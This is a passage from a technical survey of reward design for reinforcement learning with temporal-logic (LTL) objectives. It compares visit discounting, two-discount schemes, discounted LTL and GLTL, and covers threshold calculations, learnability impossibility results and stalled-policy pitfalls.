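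This makes transient visits harder to deal with. The obvious response is to raise ζ, but if γ is fixed, raising ζ far enough brings the frequency inversion back.

### The two-discount scheme

Bozkurt and colleagues had already published a reward in 2019 that discounts more heavily in accepting states than in other states. In an accepting state, the agent receives a reward of 1−γ_B, and all later rewards are multiplied by γ_B. In any other state, it receives nothing, and later rewards are multiplied by γ, which is closer to one than γ_B.

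If γ = 1, this is visit discounting with ζ = γ_B, already normalised. Xuan and colleagues list several later works that use the scheme with γ = 1. Bozkurt and colleagues kept γ below one to preserve the convergence guarantee, because standard learning algorithms can converge to wrong values when γ = 1, as a later section discusses. Hahn and colleagues prefer visit discounting because it has one parameter instead of two that depend on each other.

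For the certain two-step loop, let V be the value at an accepting state. The agent receives 1−γ_B there, spends one step elsewhere and is back where it started, so

V = (1−γ_B) + γ_B·γ·V, which gives V = (1−γ_B)/(1−γγ_B).

The lucky gambler never leaves the accepting states. Its value there is exactly 1 whatever γ is, so the gamble as a whole is worth p. (Both values again leave out the factor γ for the shared first step.)

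At γ = 0.99 and γ_B = 0.9, the certain loop is worth 0.917. It ranks above the gamble with p = 0.9, which the constant-discount scheme wrongly ranks first. But with p = 0.95 the gamble ranks first, so a perfect learner would fail one run in twenty on a task it could always complete.

The delay inversion can also still occur. For the formula F goal, the risky route ranks first when γ^d < p, as under the constant-discount scheme, regardless of γ_B. The benefit is that γ can now be very close to one while γ_B still discounts noticeably at each visit.

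Bozkurt and colleagues used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999 in their experiments. In one, a robot on a slippery grid has to settle in one of several safe cells and never enter an unsafe one. If it takes the shortest route from one corner to a safe cell, it has a 20% chance of slipping into an unsafe cell. After 100,000 episodes of Q-learning, the robot took a longer route that reaches a safe cell with probability one. At γ = 0.99999, a detour of fixed length would have to add more than 22,000 steps before the risky route ranked first. With a constant discount of 0.9, three extra steps would be enough.

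If a designer uses visit discounting but also keeps a step discount, each accepting visit multiplies later rewards by ζγ and every other step multiplies them by γ. This is the two-discount scheme with γ_B = ζγ, except for the size of the reward, which doesn't affect the ranking.

### Why γ has to approach one faster than γ_B

The value of the two-step loop depends mainly on one number, the ratio

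c = (1−γ)/(1−γ_B).

It compares the loss from an ordinary step with the loss from an accepting visit. Since 1−γγ_B equals (1−γ_B) + γ_B(1−γ), dividing the numerator and denominator of V by 1−γ_B gives

V = 1/(1 + γ_B·c).

If the designer moves both discounts towards one but keeps c fixed, V tends to 1/(1+c), which is below 1 for any positive c. A gamble with p above 1/(1+c) therefore still ranks first in the limit. With c = 1 the two discounts are equal, and the limit is 1/2, the loop's average reward. With c = 0.1 the limit is 0.909, and with c = 0.01 it is 0.990.

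V tends to 1 only if c tends to 0. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore make γ_B a function of γ such that (1−γ)/(1−γ_B) tends to 0 as γ tends to 1. They prove that, under this condition, every policy's value tends to its satisfaction probability. They also prove that there is a threshold below 1 such that, for any larger γ, every policy that maximizes the discounted value has the highest possible satisfaction probability.

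Longer patrols need a smaller ratio. If the certain loop takes k steps, with one accepting visit and k−1 other steps, its value is (1−γ_B)/(1−γ_B·γ^(k−1)). With c fixed, this tends to 1/(1+(k−1)c). The table gives the value for three pairs of discounts. Any gamble whose success probability is above the number shown outranks the patrol:

| Steps per round | γ_B = 0.99, γ = 0.99 | γ_B = 0.9, γ = 0.99 | γ_B = 0.99, γ = 0.99999 |
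|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.503 | 0.917 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.105 | 0.562 | 0.991 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 0.150 | 0.911 |

Even with the settings in the last column, which the 2019 experiments used, a perfect learner would choose a gamble that fails 8% of the time over a 100-step patrol.

A low γ_B makes c small without an extreme γ, but it also gives too much weight to transient visits, because γ_B plays the role of ζ. Ranking policy X above policy Y requires γ_B above 0.960. When γ is 0.99, ranking the certain two-step loop above a gamble with p = 0.9 requires γ_B below 0.917, so no γ_B ranks both pairs correctly. Raising γ to 0.999 raises the upper limit to 0.991, and any γ_B between 0.960 and 0.991 then ranks both pairs correctly.

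The condition is still in use, and *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) states it in the same form. In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) give a convenient way to set the discounts for a related logic that also covers real-valued signals and deadlines. They choose a small number r, give a reward of r in accepting states, and set the discounts to 1−r there and 1−r² elsewhere. One parameter then controls both discounts, and the ratio c equals r. With r = 0.1 the discounts are 0.9 and 0.99, and with r = 0.01 they are 0.99 and 0.9999.

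In their experiments, however, they set both discounts to 0.99, the default of their learning algorithm, "for simplicity". That makes c equal to 1 and turns the reward back into a constant-discount scheme. The agents still learned to satisfy the formulas in all or nearly all test runs on most of the simulated control tasks. In these tasks, the agent had to visit one region and then another, stay within safe limits and, in the harder version, return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit. A frequency inversion had little chance of occurring, because an agent that has visited both regions and keeps within the limits is in accepting states almost all the time. A robot that has to keep walking between two distant places spends more of its time outside accepting states, and with both discounts at 0.99 the first column of the table applies to it.

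## Setting the parameters when transition probabilities are unknown

We have worked out every threshold for an environment with known transition probabilities, but in practice the designer has to choose γ, ζ or γ_B before training, when those probabilities are unknown.

### How close to one γ must be

To avoid a delay inversion, γ^d must exceed p, where d is the certain route's extra delay. It is enough that

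1 − γ < (1−p)/d,

because p^(1/d) is never larger than 1 − (1−p)/d. The condition is nearly exact when p is close to one. For p = 0.999 and d = 1,000, it requires 1−γ to be below one in a million. Deep-learning software usually stores numbers in single precision, and the closest such number to 0.999999 is about 0.99999899. This is slightly too low, so the gamble still ranks first.

To use this condition, the designer needs an upper limit on the delay and a lower limit on how often the safest gamble fails. If the agent's moves are reliable, a map may be enough to set the limit on delay. The limit on failure is harder to set, because a gamble that fails once in a thousand tries and one that fails once in a billion will usually both look safe after a hundred tries.

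### A sufficient condition for visit discounting

Under visit discounting, ζ affects which policy ranks first only if no policy is certain. For that case, Hahn and colleagues gave a sufficient condition for the best policy to rank first in their 2018 paper, using two quantities:

- f_max is the largest expected number of accepting visits before a run settles in a closed set, over all deterministic memoryless policies and all starting states.
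- δ is the gap between the best satisfaction probability and the next best.

The condition is

(1−ζ)·f_max < δ.

To see why, take a run that makes n accepting visits and then fails. Its normalised return is 1−ζⁿ, which is at most n(1−ζ). A policy's normalised value therefore exceeds its satisfaction probability by at most (1−ζ)·f_max, and it never falls below that probability. A policy that is not optimal has a satisfaction probability at least δ below the best. Under the condition, the excess from transient visits is smaller than δ, so the policy's value stays below that of the best policy.

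In the previous section's example, policy X succeeds with probability 0.90 and makes no transient visits, while policy Y makes ten accepting visits and then succeeds with probability 0.85. So f_max = 10 and δ = 0.05, and the condition requires ζ above 0.995, while the exact threshold is 0.960. The condition is stricter than necessary mainly because f_max also counts Y's ten early visits on successful runs, where they do no harm.

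### How much a given ζ can cost

Voloshin and colleagues instead bound the satisfaction probability that an agent can lose at a given ζ. Let O_π be the expected number of accepting visits on those runs of policy π that fail. The policy with the highest value then falls short of the best satisfaction probability by at most

2·log(1/ζ)·sup O_π,

where log is the natural logarithm and sup O_π is the least upper bound of O_π over all policies. (They write γ for ζ.) This bound doesn't involve δ, which makes it easier to use when two policies are almost equally good.

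The factor 2 is unnecessary. It comes from adding the errors for the best policy and the chosen policy, but only the chosen policy's error can contribute to the loss, because a policy's value is never below its satisfaction probability. The proof also replaces the probability of failure with 1. Keeping that probability gives a sharper bound of (1−ζ) times the largest expected number of transient visits, with successful runs counted as zero. For Y, this expected number is 0.15 · 10 = 1.5.

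| ζ | Published bound | Sharper bound | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.026 | 0.075 | 0.05 |
| 0.97 | 0.609 | 0.045 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.201 | 0.015 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.020 | 0.0015 | 0 |

The loss here can only be 0 or 0.05, so any bound below 0.05 proves that the agent chooses X. The sharper bound is below 0.05 at ζ = 0.97, while the published one is below 0.05 only when ζ is above about 0.9975.

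### When the bounds are useless

A bound of 1 or more is useless because no policy can lose more than 1. The bound can easily be this large when failure is rare. For example, a loop that is accepting at every step and has a one-in-a-million chance of failing each time makes about a million accepting visits before it fails, so the published bound drops below 1 only when 1−ζ is below 5·10⁻⁷. If some policy satisfies the goal with certainty, the actual loss is zero at every ζ, but the bound can still be far above 1.

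If the agent can make the risk arbitrarily small, sup O_π and the bound are both infinite. Voloshin and colleagues reply that computers have finite precision, so there are finitely many policies and the bound is finite. But a finite bound can still be far too large to use.

The larger difficulty is that f_max, δ and O_π all depend on the unknown transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues made this objection in 2021 to both visit discounting and the two-discount scheme. Each method provably has a good enough parameter value, but designers can't compute it, so they pick a large default and hope it is large enough.

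A worst-case calculation doesn't help much either. Palasamudram and colleagues proved that δ is at least (2D)^(−2|A||S|) · 2^(−2|S|) for tasks of reaching a goal. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and D is the largest common denominator of the probabilities for any one state and action. With four states, two actions and probabilities in tenths, this limit is about 6·10⁻²⁴. From any state, a run has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of settling within four steps, so it settles within 40,000 steps on average. Hahn and colleagues' condition then holds for any 1−ζ below about 1.5·10⁻²⁸. Double-precision numbers just below one are about 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so a computer would round this ζ to exactly one.

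### No discounted reward suits every environment

Perhaps a better-designed reward would not need this knowledge. To meet the standard of Alur and colleagues, it would have to preserve optimality, meaning that every policy with the highest return also has the highest satisfaction probability, whatever the transition probabilities are.

They proved that no discounted reward machine does this even for F goal, using the earlier argument that a gamble can outrank a very slow but certain route. The counterexample has only four states: a start, a goal, a waiting cell and a dead end. So even in a tiny environment, a designer who knows every state and action but not the transition probabilities cannot choose such a reward.

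Average reward avoids this problem for F goals but not for GF g, if the reward machine reads only labels. Such a machine must give a higher average reward to a run where g holds at every step than to one where g never holds. If g holds infinitely often but extremely rarely, the average reward is close to that of a run where g never holds. A gamble on g holding at every step then ranks higher if its success probability is close enough to one. Le and colleagues avoided this result by using a machine that also reads states and actions.

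The designer might also change the environment during training, as visit discounting does when it adds an end state. Alur and colleagues allowed any change that a program can simulate without knowing the probabilities, and asked whether some such change, together with a fixed reward, always preserves optimality. For average reward, the answer is yes, because Le and colleagues' machine preserves optimality and leaving the environment unchanged counts as an allowed change. The 2021 theorems don't settle the question for discounted reward. Palasamudram and colleagues overstate these theorems by describing them as ruling out any reduction from reachability to discounted reward.

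### How a tiny risk changes the best action

In their 2023 paper on discounted LTL, Alur and colleagues explain the underlying problem using an example with one safe state and two actions. The task is to stay in the safe state forever. In environment A, action a₁ always keeps the agent there, and a₂ sends it to a trap with a tiny probability r. In environment B, the effects of the two actions are swapped.

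Let r be one in a million. Always choosing a₁ satisfies the formula with probability one in A and zero in B, although the transition probabilities in the two environments differ by at most r. No policy does well in both, because an agent that stays safe forever must use at least one action infinitely often, and in one of the environments that action eventually leads to the trap. If the agent tries each action 100,000 times, it has a 90% chance of never entering the trap, in which case it has no basis for choosing between the actions.

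Discounting makes the two actions nearly equal in value. If the agent earns 1 for every safe step and γ = 0.99, the normalised value is 1 for the right action and about 0.9999 for the wrong one. The ranking is correct, but a policy whose value is within 0.0001 of the best can be certain to fail.

Alur and colleagues proved in 2021 that this weakness is general. They call an objective robust if a policy optimal under slightly wrong probabilities is still nearly optimal under the true ones. Discounted reward is robust, but satisfaction probability is not. For the task of always staying safe, they showed that no reduction to a robust objective can guarantee that a policy close enough to the best return is also close to the best satisfaction probability. The theorem covers reductions that take at most one real step for each simulated step.

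For example, suppose *stay* always keeps the agent safe and *leap* always leads to a trap. If both probabilities change by one in a million, *stay* occasionally leads to the trap and *leap* occasionally leads to a permanent refuge. Staying forever then fails with probability one, so the policy with the highest satisfaction probability leaps at once and succeeds one time in a million. The designer doesn't know the probabilities and so must use the same reward in both environments. If that reward is robust, an optimal policy for the changed environment is also nearly optimal for the original one. Leaping is the worst policy in the original environment, so a robust reward can't make it optimal in the changed one, even though it has the highest satisfaction probability there.

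Few designers would want the agent to leap, since staying keeps it safe for a million steps on average. In cases like this, the discounted return may match what the designer wants better than the formula does.

### No number of samples is always enough

An agent might be able to learn enough about the environment to make up for the missing knowledge. The usual standard for such learning is a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. For any error ε and failure chance α, the algorithm must find a policy within ε of the best, with probability at least 1−α, after a number of samples fixed in advance. That number may depend on ε, α, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities.

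In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin proved that such a guarantee is possible if and only if the formula is finitary. A formula is finitary if there is a number H such that the first H labels of any run determine whether the run satisfies it. "Reach the goal within 100 steps" is finitary, but F goal, GF g and the patrol formula are not. The theorem holds even if the agent can sample any state and action without first having to reach that state. Alur and colleagues independently proved the weaker result that no PAC algorithm exists for the whole class of safety formulas.

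Yang and colleagues' small example is a pair of environments with the task F h. From the start, one action leads to h with probability p and the other leads to a dead end with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. The two environments differ only in which action does which. Until the agent has left the start at least once, it can only guess, and in at least one of the environments it guesses wrongly at least half the time. It therefore needs at least

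log(2α)/log(1−p)

samples. For α = 0.1 this is about 1,600 samples at p = 0.001 and 1.6 million at p = 0.000001. No number works for every p.

Changing the labels extends the example to other formulas. For the patrol formula, the start and h have the label g, and the dead end has the label b. The agent eventually leaves the start with probability one, so it satisfies the formula exactly when it goes to h.

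Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms on this pair, including Q-learning with Bozkurt and colleagues' two discounts. They lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001 and measured how many samples each algorithm needed to find a nearly optimal policy 90% of the time. The number rose steeply as p fell.

They conjecture that rewards with a tunable parameter become PAC-learnable once the parameter is fixed. This is plausible for the two-discount scheme with γ below one, because events far in the future hardly affect the return. It can't be true for visit discounting. In the F h example, a run that reaches h stays in accepting states forever, so the normalised value equals the probability of reaching h for any ζ, and learning to maximise it is as hard as learning F h itself.

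Adding a deadline restores a guarantee by making the task finitary. Knowing a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities is also enough, because the agent can then work out how long to look for rare events. A third option is discounted LTL, for which Alur and colleagues gave a PAC algorithm in 2023, but the agent then optimises a different objective.

### Optimal in the end, but nobody knows when

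Palasamudram and colleagues give up the fixed number of samples. Their algorithm for reaching a goal runs in stages:

1. In stage k, assume that no possible transition has a probability below 1/2^k. Set the permitted error and the permitted chance of failure to 1/2^k as well.
2. Simulate many runs and count the transitions. Mostly choose the actions that looked best in the previous stage, and sometimes choose at random.
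3. Estimate the transition probabilities cautiously from the counts. Merge sets of states in which the agent could circulate forever, then compute lower and upper bounds on the chance of reaching the goal.
4. Output the policy that looks best, and start stage k+1.

The early assumptions may be wrong, but at some stage 1/2^k falls below the smallest transition probability. From then on, each stage's policy is within 1/2^k of the best with probability at least 1−1/2^k. Once 1/2^k is also smaller than δ, a policy that close to the best must be optimal. The bounds on the failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability one only finitely many stages fail, and from some stage on each stage's policy is optimal.

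The result requires finite sets of states and actions that the agent knows, and a simulator that it can reset to the start. The approach also works for LTL, because satisfying a formula reduces to reaching the right part of the product. Palasamudram and colleagues present their guarantee as stronger than Le and colleagues' convergence in value. The difference is small when the algorithm chooses among finitely many policies, because values that converge to the best value must then eventually equal it. The main advances are that the new analysis ties the decisive stage to properties of the environment and that the algorithm comes with an implementation.

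This doesn't contradict the impossibility results. A PAC guarantee needs one number of samples that works for every environment, but here the decisive stage depends on the environment and can be arbitrarily late. Suppose that training on the F h pair stops after a million samples and p is one in ten million. With probability at least 90%, the agent has seen no exit from the start, so in at least one of the two environments it outputs the wrong action at least 45% of the time. More training would eventually fix this, but for any fixed amount of training, a small enough p causes the same failure. The algorithm is also consistent with the theorem about discounted reward machines, because it uses no discounted reward and keeps tightening its assumptions.

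The proof requires far too many samples to collect in practice. If ten steps are enough to judge a policy, the formula for stage 10 gives more than 10⁷⁰ samples for each relevant action. The implementation makes practical adjustments and uses far fewer. Palasamudram and colleagues tested it on nine standard problems, with ten trials each, and the policy's success probability typically settled by stage 2. One of the nine, "Zeroconf", does not test learning, because the best possible success probability there is 0 and every policy is optimal.

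On a version of the dining philosophers problem, the policy's success probability settled at stage 2, but the lower and upper bounds began to converge only around stage 16. Between those stages, the agent had a good policy but no evidence that it was good. Even close bounds are reliable only if the current assumption about the smallest transition probability is true, and the agent can't check that from its samples. A designer who wants to stop training with a guarantee must get a lower limit on that probability from another source, such as the robot's physics or the simulator's source code.

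## When waiting costs nothing: stalled policies and safe ways to reward speed

Removing the discount on time can cause a problem even when the designer knows every transition probability. Visit discounting gives a slow success the same return as a fast one, so an agent can delay the task without lowering its return, but it fails if it delays forever.

### An agent that never starts

Suppose the formula is F goal and the start cell has two actions. *Wait* leaves the agent where it is, and *go* takes it to the goal, after which the automaton stays in its accepting state forever. Under visit discounting, *go* has a normalised value of 1. *Wait* earns no reward but is not discounted, so its value is the best value available one step later, which is also 1.

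Learning programs usually turn value estimates into a policy by choosing the action with the highest estimate in each state. Here the two actions tie, so the program may choose *wait*. The agent then stays in the same state and makes the same choice at every step, so it never leaves the start and its satisfaction probability is zero.

The reward still ranks the policies correctly. An agent that waits for any fixed number of steps and then goes gets a return of 1, and an agent that waits forever gets 0. The error arises when the program derives a policy from the values. *Wait* is worth 1 only if the agent goes later, and the policy doesn't ensure that it will.

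Noise can turn the tie into a clear preference for waiting. Suppose *go* succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a trap. Q-learning moves the estimate for *wait* towards the larger of the two current estimates for the start cell. That target is never below the estimate for *wait*, which can therefore rise but never fall.

The estimate for *go* can rise or fall. If each update covers a tenth of the distance to its target, ten successes in a row raise the estimate from 0.9 to 0.965. While it is high, the agent may try *wait* often enough to bring the estimate for *wait* close to 0.965 too. One failure then lowers the estimate for *go* to 0.869, and *wait* ranks first. With more training, the estimate for *go* settles near 0.9, but the estimate for *wait* stays close to 0.965.

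### What a small time discount costs

Discounting steps outside the accepting states breaks the tie between *go* and *wait*. With γ = 0.999 on those steps, as in the two-discount scheme, *go* has a value of 0.999 and *wait* about 0.998, because waiting once delays the goal by one step.

The same discount brings back the delay inversion. A gamble that succeeds with probability p ranks above a certain route that takes d extra steps when γ^d < p. At γ = 0.999, a gamble with p = 0.9 therefore ranks first once the certain route takes at least 106 extra steps.

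| γ | Lead of *go* over *wait* | Extra steps that put a gamble with p = 0.9 first | Extra steps that put a gamble with p = 0.99 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 11 | 2 |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 106 | 11 |
| 0.99999 | 0.00001 | 10,536 | 1,006 |

Changing γ can't improve both sides of this table at once. A learner whose estimates are off by 0.005 can tell *go* from *wait* at γ = 0.99 but not at 0.999. But at 0.99, a detour of 11 steps is enough to make the learner prefer a policy that fails one run in ten.

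### A value equation with infinitely many solutions

The tie is part of a wider problem with γ = 1. Most learning algorithms find values by solving the Bellman equation, which sets the value of each state equal to its reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Without a discount on ordinary steps, this equation can have many solutions, only one of which gives the true expected returns.

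Xuan and colleagues show this with three states. From s₁, action α leads to s₂, which is accepting and loops forever. Action β leads to s₃, which also loops forever but is not accepting. With reward 1−γ_B and discount γ_B in the accepting state, the equations are

- V(s₂) = 1 − γ_B + γ_B·V(s₂), so V(s₂) = 1
- V(s₃) = V(s₃), which holds for every number

The true value of s₃ is 0, because the agent never earns a reward there. But V(s₃) = 2 also solves the equation, and a learner that reaches this solution chooses β and fails with certainty. If γ is below one, the second equation becomes V(s₃) = γ·V(s₃), and 0 is the only solution.

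A wrong value for a trap also affects the values of the states that lead to it. If the trap has the value c, a gamble appears to be worth p + (1−p)c. For p = 0.9 and c = 0.5 this is 0.95, so the certain policy still ranks first, but its lead has halved. At c = 1 the two policies tie. At c = 2 the gamble appears to be worth 1.1 and ranks first, so a bad solution can restore the inversion that visit discounting removes.

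Xuan and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, the true values are the only solution if γ is below one, or if γ is one and every state in a rejecting closed set has the value 0. A rejecting closed set, such as {s₃}, is a closed set with no accepting state. The second condition works because a run outside these sets either keeps reaching accepting states, where γ_B still discounts, or eventually enters a rejecting closed set, where the value is known to be 0.

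### Why estimates should start at zero

If the environment is unknown, a learner can't identify which closed sets are rejecting, but it can start all its estimates at zero. A rejecting closed set has no reward and no discount, so each update there only averages the estimates of states in the same set, and estimates that all start at zero stay at zero.

Xuan and Wang (2024), in *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward*, prove that this is enough when the policy is fixed and the transition probabilities are known. They repeatedly replace every estimate with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. With γ = 1 and a start at zero, the largest error after k updates is at most

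(1 − (1−γ_B)·ε^n)^⌊k/(n+1)⌋

times the largest true value. Here ε is a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities, n is the number of non-accepting states outside the rejecting closed sets, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

A single update may not reduce the largest error, since most states have no discount. But from any of the n states, a run reaches an accepting state or a rejecting closed set within n steps with probability at least ε^n. So after n+1 updates, some discounting has affected every estimate that could still be wrong.

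Their test case has three states and no randomness. The accepting state a leads to b, b leads back to a, and c leads to b. All true values are 1, so every error starts at 1. With γ_B = 0.99, the largest error falls to 0.99 after three updates, matching the bound, and then shrinks by the same factor every two updates. By our calculation, the error drops below 0.01 after 919 updates, while the bound guarantees this only after 1,377.

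The bound can be very loose for random environments. With ε = 0.1, n = 10 and γ_B = 0.99, it guarantees an error below 0.01 only after about 5·10¹³ updates. The result shows that the method converges to the right values, but it helps little in deciding when to stop.

Starting every estimate at one has the opposite effect. Bozkurt and colleagues warn that Q-learning without discounting then can't lower any estimate. The equation already holds in every state. A trap keeps the value 1 because its only successor has the value 1, and an accepting state keeps it because 1−γ_B+γ_B·1 = 1. This mistake is easy to make because programmers often start estimates high to encourage an agent to try every action.

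Xuan and Wang leave open whether their result extends to methods that change the policy as they run, such as Q-learning. A new policy can create a new rejecting closed set, as in the *wait*/*go* example. Under *go*, the start cell correctly has the value 1. If the program then switches to *wait*, the start cell becomes a rejecting closed set and its value should be 0, but it stays at 1.

In this example, the program avoids the error if it resets all estimates to zero before evaluating a new policy and changes an action only when the new one is strictly better. Starting from *wait*, it computes a value of 0, finds that *go* gives 1, and switches. Starting from *go*, it finds a tie and keeps *go*.

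A neural network's estimates in a trap can drift away from zero even if they began there, because training the network on one state also changes its estimates for others.

### Probability first, speed second

A designer who wants the agent to hurry can evaluate success and speed separately, first comparing policies by satisfaction probability and then using discounted reward only to choose among those with the highest probability.

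The table applies this to F goal with a reward of 1 on arrival and γ = 0.95. The agent can gamble, take a corridor of ten or thirty steps, or wait.

| Policy | Satisfaction probability | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble for one step | 0.9 | 0.855 |
| Ten-step corridor | 1 | 0.599 |
| Wait five steps, then take the ten-step corridor | 1 | 0.463 |
| Thirty-step corridor | 1 | 0.215 |
| Wait forever | 0 | 0 |

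Discounted return alone would select the gamble. If we first keep only the policies that satisfy the goal with probability one, the ten-step corridor has the highest return. The agent neither gambles nor stalls, and any other γ between 0 and 1 would give the same choice. The designer still has to state which objective has priority and what the second reward is, but no longer has to find a γ that ranks risky policies below certain ones.

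Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2020), in *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, turn this idea into an optimisation problem for environments with known transition probabilities. The second reward can be anything the designer likes and needn't have any connection with the formula. The method works as follows:

1. Build the product MDP, and make a copy with the end state that Hahn and colleagues introduced. A policy reaches the end state with probability one exactly when it satisfies the formula with probability one, whatever ζ is.
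2. For the copy, introduce a variable for the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state before it reaches the end. Linear equations make these numbers consistent with the transition probabilities and require the agent to reach the end with certainty.
3. For the original product, introduce a second set of variables for the *discounted* expected number of times. The discounted return is a weighted sum of these.
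4. Add a yes-or-no variable for each state and action, so that both sets of numbers describe the same deterministic policy.
5. Maximise the discounted return subject to all these conditions.

Kalagarla and colleagues tested it on a robot that must keep checking on a baby and returning to its charger, avoid a danger zone, and notify an adult if it disturbs the baby. They used γ = 0.9, at which the constant-discount scheme got several of the earlier examples wrong. Discounting did no harm here because it only ranked policies certain to satisfy the formula. When they lowered the reward for moving up, the robot took a different route to the baby and still satisfied the formula.

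The computing time is hard to predict. On a 10×10 grid with 22,800 yes-or-no variables, the solver took 46 seconds when each step at the baby's location earned 10, and 5,092 seconds (about 85 minutes) when it earned 50. The method also requires some policy to satisfy the formula with probability one. Kalagarla and colleagues leave lower probabilities and unknown environments to future work.

They are also limited to searching deterministic, memoryless policies on the product. Suppose the agent must visit g infinitely often but earns 1 for every step at another place h, one step away. At γ = 0.9, the only certain policy of this kind alternates between the two places and, starting at h, returns 5.26. An agent that leaves h with probability 0.01 at each step also visits g infinitely often with probability one, and it returns 9.91. Smaller probabilities bring the return closer to 10, but an agent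 that never leaves fails the formula. So no certain policy is best overall. Limiting the search guarantees that a best one exists within it, but with a lower return.

Strict priority can also be too strict, since the agent will take a detour of a million steps to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of failure. A designer can prevent this by setting a tolerance, for example by maximising speed among all policies within 0.01 of the best satisfaction probability. The agent then gives up at most 0.01 in satisfaction probability, however long the detour it avoids. With a fixed γ, the loss it accepts grows with the number of steps saved.

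### When the faster policy is the right one

Sometimes the designer wants the faster, less certain policy. Suppose a packing robot can place a parcel in 10 steps with a 1% chance of dropping it, or in 60 steps with no chance of dropping it. In 6,000 steps, the fast method packs 594 parcels on average and the slow one packs 100. If a dropped parcel costs little, few warehouse managers would choose the slow method, even though it has a higher satisfaction probability for each parcel.

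Jackermeier and Abate designed DeepLTL for users who care about efficiency in this way, so its objective discounts every step, not just visits to accepting states. The designer chooses a single number, γ, which sets how much probability of success to trade for fewer steps.

Their results include a case where the value of γ matters. On one task in a flat world of coloured regions, DeepLTL succeeded in practically every run and took 37 steps on average. An older method, GCRL-LTL, took 18 steps but succeeded in only 64% of runs. If every successful run took the average number of steps, the discounted returns at their γ of 0.98 would be about 0.47 for DeepLTL and 0.45 for GCRL-LTL. At γ = 0.97 they would be about 0.32 and 0.37, so GCRL-LTL would rank first despite its lower success rate.

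Their training reward penalizes risk more than the stated objective does. The agent trains on short sequences of places to reach and places to avoid. It receives 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for entering a forbidden place, which ends the episode. A gamble that succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in a forbidden place is therefore worth 2p−1 before discounting, rather than p. At γ = 0.94, the gamble beats a ten-step safe detour only if p is above about 0.77, compared with 0.54 under the stated objective.

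DeepLTL's success rates ranged from 0.86 to 1.00 across 16 complex tasks that can be completed in finite time. The experiments don't show how much of the remaining failure comes from discounting, because Jackermeier and Abate didn't train a version without it. They do describe how to train one, using the formulas the agent will face and flagging whether each step of a sequence ends in an accepting visit.

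### A discount for each part of the formula

A single γ discounts every part of a task at the same rate. In 2014, Shaull Almagor, Udi Boker and Orna Kupferman proposed discounted LTL, a finer approach in which the designer attaches discounts to individual temporal operators. Each run then receives a score between 0 and 1 for how well it satisfies the formula.

Alur and colleagues give the rules for the version they studied in 2023, where every operator has a discount λ below one:

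- "Eventually p" scores λ^n if p first holds at step n, as for F goal earlier.
- "Always p" scores 1−λ^n if p first fails at step n, and 1 if it never does.
- "Not" subtracts the score from 1, "or" takes the higher of two scores, and "and" takes the lower.

With λ = 0.99, a safety condition that fails at step 10 scores 0.10, and one that fails at step 500 scores 0.99, so late failures hardly lower the score. For a robot that should run safely for years, λ must be much closer to one.

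For GF g in the patrol formula, the designer chooses two discounts. The discount on G sets how much visits in the distant future matter, and the discount on F sets how much a long gap lowers the score. The shortfall at each step is 1 minus the score of "eventually g" at that step. Each shortfall is discounted by the step at which it occurs, and the run's score is 1 minus the largest discounted shortfall.

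Since only the largest shortfall counts, visits to g do not add up as they do under the constant-discount scheme. With both discounts at 0.99, the certain two-step loop scores 0.99. A successful gamble, where g holds at every step from step 1, also scores 0.99, and a failed one, where g never holds, scores 0. The gamble scores 0.99p on average, so the certain loop ranks first for every p below one.

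Long gaps between visits still lower a policy's score. A patrol that is certain to visit g at step 1 and then every ten steps scores 0.915, and a gamble ranks above it if p exceeds about 0.924. With a gap of 100 steps, p only has to exceed 0.386. Under the constant-discount scheme at the same γ, p = 0.11 was enough to beat the ten-step patrol.

Using several different discounts can make the best policy very complicated. Alur and colleagues show this with an agent that leaves the start at a random time, stays at p₁ for any length of time it chooses, and then moves permanently to p₂. The formula combines "eventually always p₁" with "eventually p₂". The first "eventually" has discount λ₁, and the other two operators share a larger discount λ₂.

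For λ₁ = 0.9 and λ₂ = 0.99, we calculate that an agent that left the start after one step should stay at p₁ for 74 steps, and one that left after 20 steps should stay for 203. The best stay grows with the delay at the start, which has no upper limit, so no finite memory is enough. If all operators share the same discount, a finite reward machine can compute the score, and ordinary discounted learning applies.

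### Operators that expire

*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) expresses urgency as a random deadline. In geometric LTL (GLTL), each temporal operator has a fixed chance of expiring at every step. "Eventually goal" means the agent reaches the goal before the operator expires, and "always safe" means the agent stays safe until the operator expires. An operator that survives each step with probability μ lasts 1/(1−μ) steps on average, so by choosing μ the designer sets roughly how long each part of the task should remain in force.

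The motivating example for the logic is a small environment in which the agent must reach a goal without entering a bad state. Action a₁ always passes through a bad state on the way to the goal. Action a₂ avoids that state with probability 1−p and otherwise leaves the agent in another bad state forever. Only a₂ can satisfy the formula, so it is better for every p below one.

A reward of 1 at the goal and a penalty of r for each step in a bad state can't always express this. With γ = 0.8 and p = 0.1, any r above 0.16 makes a₂ the better choice. With p = 0.3, no penalty makes a₂ better, because a₂ incurs the penalty forever if it slips, while a₁ incurs it only once. No positive penalty works once p reaches 1−γ, which is only a 1% chance of slipping when γ = 0.99.

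Littman and colleagues solve this by adding a memory of whether the agent has already entered a bad state, so that only the first entry counts. (They write that the agent then takes a₁ whatever p is, but by their definition a₁ always fails, so they must mean a₂.) The trap state of an LTL automaton provides the same memory. The memory therefore repairs this example, while the expiring operators make the objective less sensitive to tiny errors in the transition probabilities.

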